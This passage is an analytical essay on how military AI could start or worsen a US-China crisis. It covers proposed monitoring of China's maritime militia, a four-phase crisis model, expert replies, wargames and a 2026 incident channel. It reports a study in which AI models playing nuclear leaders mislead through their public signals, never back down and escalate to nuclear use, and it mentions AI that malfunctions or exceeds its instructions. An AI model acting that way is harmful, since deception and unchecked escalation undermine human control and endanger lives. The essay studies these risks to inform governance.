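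But Facebook has far more data. Sisson and Patt estimate that it showed more than 10 trillion advertisements to about two billion people in 2020, or some 5,000 each. They suggest that the militia is an easier subject because it is smaller and more structured, but a smaller audience also provides less evidence. Suppose militia boats gather near a disputed reef on 20 percent of ordinary days and on 30 percent of days with an American exercise. Analysts would need about 290 days of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, based on the standard formula for comparing two proportions. That would require more than five exercise days a week for a year. If exercises raised the figure to 50 percent, about 40 days of each kind would be enough. DRM could therefore detect strong reactions but would probably miss subtle ones.

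Repetition creates another difficulty, because each exercise changes what China expects from the next. A weekly exercise soon becomes routine, and Sisson's own research suggests that targets take little notice of forces they are used to. The more often the Pentagon repeats a test, the less it resembles the unusual signal that Washington would send in a crisis. A militia captain's reaction to a coast guard exercise is also weak evidence of how Xi Jinping would react to an aircraft carrier.

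China could also deliberately mislead the system, which Facebook's customers rarely try to do. CSIS's *Signals in the Swarm*, an analysis of suspicious vessels near Taiwan, found that many of them turned off their transponders, changed names or hid their movements. Combining several sensors works well against such tricks, since a radar satellite can detect a boat that isn't broadcasting, but it doesn't help when real boats are following a misleading plan. If Beijing knew of the tests, it could order the militia to react fiercely to exercises it wanted to stop and to ignore those it was preparing to counter.

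Tests may look hostile too. China can't see that an exercise is an experiment, and it may respond with an exercise of its own. If China found out, it might treat later American warnings as more experiments and ignore a serious one. Sisson and Patt also list information operations on digital platforms as possible tests. A false or planted message, if discovered, would damage trust much more than an ordinary patrol would.

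The Pentagon could avoid some of this risk by limiting DRM to exercises it already intends to hold and randomising only their dates, which would add no provocation. It could also estimate reactions in advance, without a live test. *Anticipating Chinese Reactions to U.S. Posture Enhancements* (Gunness, Frederick and colleagues, 2022) offers a framework for assessing how China is likely to respond to planned changes in American forces in the region.

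Even without tests, the monitoring would produce false alarms because important events are rare. In a hypothetical case, analysts watch 100 boats for 100 days, and only 10 of the 10,000 vessel-days contain a meaningful deviation. The software detects 95 percent of the meaningful cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On average, it produces 9.5 true alerts and 99.9 false ones, so only about 9 alerts in 100 are true. These numbers don't come from Sisson and Patt.

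| Version of the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| Original system plus a second, independent check of equal quality | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |

The second check helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and adding sensors doesn't guarantee that. If a fishing boat leaves its usual route to shelter from a storm, a transponder, a camera and a radar satellite will all show it off that route. More sensors would confirm where the boat is but not explain why it is there. To learn why, analysts need other kinds of evidence, such as weather reports or intercepted orders.

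Narrowing the search also helps. CSIS began with 12,000 vessels travelling near Taiwan on days likely to coincide with maritime drills. Its researchers cut the number to 315 by focusing on drill zones and Chinese-flagged fishing vessels, and their classification method identified 128 of these as likely "gray zone" actors. If a filter removed nine-tenths of the ordinary vessel-days in the example above and kept all 10 meaningful ones, about half of the original software's alerts would be true. But a filter can also remove the boats that matter, particularly if their crews know its criteria.

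In calm periods, a false alarm mainly wastes an analyst's time. During a crisis, officials may have to decide before anyone can investigate, and people tend to trust automated warnings too readily. DRM could then add to the confusion that Sisson and Patt want to reduce.

### Surveillance that reassures and surveillance that threatens

DRM also conflicts with Sisson's 2021 warning that sensors deployed for other purposes would expose nuclear forces. She and Patt want persistent monitoring on land, in the air and in space, on and under the sea, and in cyberspace. A network that tracks troop movements and construction inside China could also track missile trucks.

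The tests make the problem worse. Sisson and Patt expect them to reveal China's "defensive options and operational procedures", which an attacker would want to know. The United States might collect this information to avoid a war, but a Chinese planner would have to assume it could also help Washington win one. Beijing already has such fears. Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* quotes a warning that Chinese strategists increasingly see America's non-nuclear strategic capabilities as a threat to their nuclear forces.

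Her two positions do not flatly contradict each other. In the 2021 paper, Sisson supported continued American investment in surveillance but asked for mutual controls on how states use it. The DRM paper leaves out those controls. It sets no limits on what the system may watch and has no plan for reassuring Beijing, although reassurance is central to her case for avoiding accidental war. It also leaves out the direct military exchanges that she had credited with helping Washington and Moscow understand each other. The United States might learn a great deal about China through DRM without China understanding the United States any better.

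DRM would fit Sisson's views better if the Pentagon confined it to surface ships in disputed waters and kept it away from missile bases and submarine patrol areas. Most of the data would come from commercial suppliers, so Washington could publish some of it, much as CSIS suggests publishing alerts about suspect vessels. Beijing would then know more about what the Americans were watching at sea, but it would still have to trust that they weren't using the same methods to look for its missiles.

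## How could military AI start or worsen a crisis, and what could Washington and Beijing do?

An AI system can also send a signal that nobody intended. In August 2019 the United Nations' disarmament office and two American policy institutes held a workshop on military AI in New York. Sisson, then at the Stimson Center, wrote the summary in the United Nations' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The summary records the participants' views, which were not necessarily hers.

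Participants worried that a commander who fears the enemy's software will decide faster might act on an AI system's output without checking it. They expected this time pressure to worsen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine and dismiss evidence that contradicts it. For example, if warning software reports incoming missiles but a satellite shows no launch, an officer with four minutes to decide may ignore the satellite.

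They also worried that operators have to trust systems too complex to understand, and so are less likely to notice errors, including those an enemy has planted. Linking several AI systems makes faults harder to find. An arms race makes both problems worse, because governments that want to deploy first have less time for testing and more reason to hide what they are building.

But the participants warned against alarmism. They thought AI had already improved military intelligence and might help armed forces communicate their abilities and motives. They did not estimate how likely any of the dangers were.

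### From a malfunction to a crisis

Sisson later organised such dangers into a general model in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings exchange with one American and two Chinese colleagues. Tsinghua University in Beijing posted one of the replies, Xiao (2025), on 18 November 2025, so the exchange dates from about then. All four belong to a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since October 2019.

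The model describes an "AI-powered military crisis", a confrontation between states that begins with the failure or use of an AI-enabled military system. It has four phases: initiation, action, effect and response.

Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure that can start a crisis: an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, an error they cannot identify because the model's workings are opaque or the AI is malicious, and natural interference, including from space, that distorts a signal. She divides government use into four types, according to whether a state disrupts or destroys something's function and whether it does so deliberately or by accident. Accidents include unauthorised acts.

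Suppose an uncrewed American patrol boat is shadowing a Chinese coast guard ship in the South China Sea. Glare on the patrol boat's cameras causes its software to misclassify the ship as open water (initiation). The boat turns into the ship's path at full speed (action), and three Chinese sailors die in the collision (effect). Beijing sends rescuers and uses an AI-controlled jammer to cut the radio links of every American drone nearby (response).

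The jamming is a deliberate disruption, so it can start a second crisis. The other American boats lose contact with their operators and switch to an automatic mode, and one of them fires at a Chinese helicopter. Sisson worries about this loop, in which each military response may involve more AI systems that can in turn fail or provoke the other side.

Beijing can see the collision but cannot tell that glare caused the turn, because a software error, a hacker or an order from Washington could have produced the same one. Sisson's theory of coercion suggests that China's response will depend on which explanation its leaders believe, although she does not make that connection in the paper.

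The model is less useful for automation bias. If software falsely warns a general of an attack and he sends crewed bombers, the false warning can count as the initiating failure. But none of the four phases separately covers a person's decision about whether to believe the software, which may be the best chance to stop the crisis.

### Which dangers should come first?

Sisson distinguishes governance, which aims to make these crises less likely, from preparedness, which aims to limit the harm when they happen. For example, an agreed minimum distance between uncrewed boats and other ships would be governance, while a rehearsed procedure for reporting a malfunction would be preparedness.

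Governments can't negotiate about everything at once, so Sisson offers three ways to set priorities. They could multiply the probability of each danger by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis, or start with the technologies closest to military use. The example below uses invented numbers to show how these methods can produce different priorities.

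| Danger | Chance per year | Harm score | Chance × harm | Foreseeable scenarios | Ready for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol drone hits a ship | 20% | 5 | 1 | 12 | Now |
| Surveillance software reports a false attack | 5% | 100 | 5 | 30 | In 5 years |
| Cyber tool disrupts nuclear command | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | In 2 years |

The cyber tool ranks first on probability and seriousness combined, the surveillance software on number of scenarios, and the patrol drone on maturity. The first ranking is also sensitive to the probability estimate. If the true chance of the cyber incident were 0.05 percent, the tool's score would fall to 0.5 and it would rank last.

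Sisson acknowledges that there is no accepted way to estimate such probabilities. Counting scenarios avoids that problem, but some scenarios are impossible to foresee, and an analyst can raise the count by splitting one scenario into several. Forecasts of technical maturity need constant revision. She sees no reason to think any of the methods would work better than the others, but argues that this uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Governments could also combine the methods, or give extra weight to the dangers that would harm civilians most.

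### Three replies

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who has led the American side of the dialogue, doubts that either country could verify much. He describes a "double-distinguishability problem". The same AI software may run on civilian and military networks, and outsiders can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. Inspectors could learn more by examining the software, but they might also learn how to defeat it.

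Kahl therefore looks for "no-regrets" measures worth taking even without strict verification. The two countries could agree on a list of incident types, compare testing procedures without sharing code, and give notice of exercises with drone swarms. They could also require a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters. In the example, that rule would have stopped the shot at the helicopter but not the collision, because the first boat never used a weapon.

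Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua, agrees that there is too little data on real military failures to calculate probabilities. He would start with technologies close to deployment and keep watching the less mature ones. He would also have militaries log errors and cases where a system's decisions differ sharply from what its operators expected.

Sun's more important objection is that human control may be nominal. Militaries distinguish between systems that need a person's approval, systems that a person only supervises, and systems that run without either. But an officer with ten seconds to approve each target can meet an approval requirement without exercising much judgment. Sun wants strict human control over nuclear command and lethal targeting, but would let some surveillance and logistics systems become more autonomous because they don't kill anyone directly. The exception for surveillance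 needs care, since a false report could start a war.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, emphasises the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals less secure. The American export controls that Sisson criticised in 2022 are a leading example in the reply.

Xiao goes too far, however, in reading Sisson's remark about unknown probabilities as a description of this dilemma. Not knowing how often software fails is a different problem from not knowing what a rival intends, and better testing would help only with the first. Xiao also calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward", but Kahl points out that Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals at the height of the Cold War, when they had little trust in each other. Xiao and Kahl disagree less than this suggests, because Xiao thinks technical discussions, such as ranking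 risks together, could help build trust.

In her closing comment, Sisson accepts that her model leaves out technical detail and politics. She finds most discussion either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to guide them, and wants a simple structure that helps people from both countries talk about the choices. Her goal, she writes, "is not to prove or to predict" but to be useful. That is a fair defence of the model as an agenda for talks, but officials also need evidence about how people and machines behave in a crisis to know which measures would work.

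### Evidence from simulated crises

In early 2023, the Washington research institute CSIS ran the games described in its paper *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They led Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. One received intelligence on Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the researchers had scripted to grow steadily more aggressive over three rounds.

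CSIS's main finding was that AI did not change the players' basic strategy. Both groups combined diplomacy with economic, informational and military pressure. They did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded to the initial crisis or how they judged the nuclear risk.

The other main finding was that AI would change how states fight by leading them to choose targets within each other's networks of sensors, computers and weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed disrupting Purple's decision-making systems to slow the crisis, while those who didn't preferred to hit Purple's weapons. But this difference was not statistically significant either, so the finding relies mostly on what the players said.

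In the third round, after Purple had launched widespread conventional strikes, the groups' responses did differ significantly. The group that knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes. The other group hit back harder, though without nuclear weapons, hoping that a strong blow would make up for its ignorance and end the fighting.

This result only weakly supports Sisson's and Kahl's interest in transparency. CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups. If these comparisons were independent and AI knowledge made no difference, there would be about a 26 percent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level. The findings of no difference are also weak, because the groups were so small. If 20 percent of one group picked an option, about 65 percent of the other would have to pick it for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

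The games also couldn't measure the effect of AI itself, because both groups faced a rival that used it. They tested only the effect of knowing that the rival used AI. Purple's attacks were deliberate, so the games covered only the response phase of Sisson's model and can't show whether leaders would recognise an accident.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London instead had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident, much as only Washington would know about the glare in the collision example.

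No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, a figure that made headlines. All-out strategic attacks were rare, however.

Deadlines strongly affected the results. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to winning 75 percent. Payne describes one model as seemingly passive until a deadline threatened it with defeat, when it became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack. A military that tested an AI adviser only in scenarios without deadlines could therefore misjudge the advice it would give in a crisis.

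The study doesn't show that AI would start a nuclear war. Every game had a winner, and such a contest may encourage escalation that a real leader would avoid. The models also had full command, which the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi rules out for nuclear weapons. The AI Frontiers article argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats. Sisson's model can account for those threats, since a crisis can begin with something as small as a collision at sea.

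The people CSIS studied had no AI advisers, and Payne studied only AI systems. Neither tested what happens when a person has minutes to accept or reject an AI system's advice, which is when the automation bias that worried participants in the 2019 workshop would appear. An experiment on that situation would be more useful to Sisson's argument than either study.

### From a shared principle to an incident channel

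American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said at Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the experts in the Track II dialogue had already found that they agreed on this. The talks may have helped, but the order of events does not prove this.

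Progress then slowed. China raised AI when Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but according to CNAS (2026), the two did not discuss it in depth and no further talks had followed by early May 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that neither country joined a declaration at the third international summit on responsible military AI. Later in May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

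In the Tsinghua collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun recommends caution on military subjects. He would first build on the nuclear principle, for example by persuading other nuclear powers to adopt it, rather than rush into detailed military talks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

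Sisson made a more specific proposal in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), which gives one American and one Chinese view. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) attributes the paper to Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell that this had happened.

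This rule is narrower than the complete ban on attacking nuclear command systems that she wanted in 2021, since a president could still order an attack. It is also narrower than Kahl's proposed pledge not to use AI to interfere with those systems at all. That may make it easier to accept, though no easier to verify.

Jiang wanted to bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words for different levels of autonomy. The Track II teams have published Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), but it lists American and Chinese definitions side by side, which can show where the two sides disagree but doesn't settle the disagreement.

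Jiang also worried about automated cyber defences. One country's software might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Sisson's rule would cover this only if the two countries agreed on when a defensive response becomes an attack. To address this risk, Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents.

Officials soon agreed on something similar. They held an AI dialogue that September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's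 preferred name for AI, where Beijing wrote "AI".

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes these steps as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They are voluntary, do not limit what either country builds, and include no verification or enforcement. In Sisson's terms, the channel is mainly a form of preparedness, while the dialogue could lead to governance.

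It is unclear whether the channel would cover the kind of crisis she describes. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American effort, presented it as a way to give rapid warning of serious incidents involving advanced models. A patrol boat ramming a ship, however, is a matter for the armed forces. The next talks were due in November but had not taken place by the 17th. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

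A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. The automated exchanges that Jiang fears could be over long before then. Kahl's idea of standard procedures for reporting unintended effects would help more if both governments let junior officers use them without waiting for permission.

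Beijing would still need a reason to believe the message, because a deliberate attacker could also claim to have made a mistake. After the collision in the example, Washington could recall its other boats and share the error log from the one that crashed, the kind of record Sun wants militaries to keep, to make its explanation more credible. But the log might reveal how American drones find and follow ships. Before an accident, when neither is under pressure to retaliate, the two governments would need to agree on what they could safely share.
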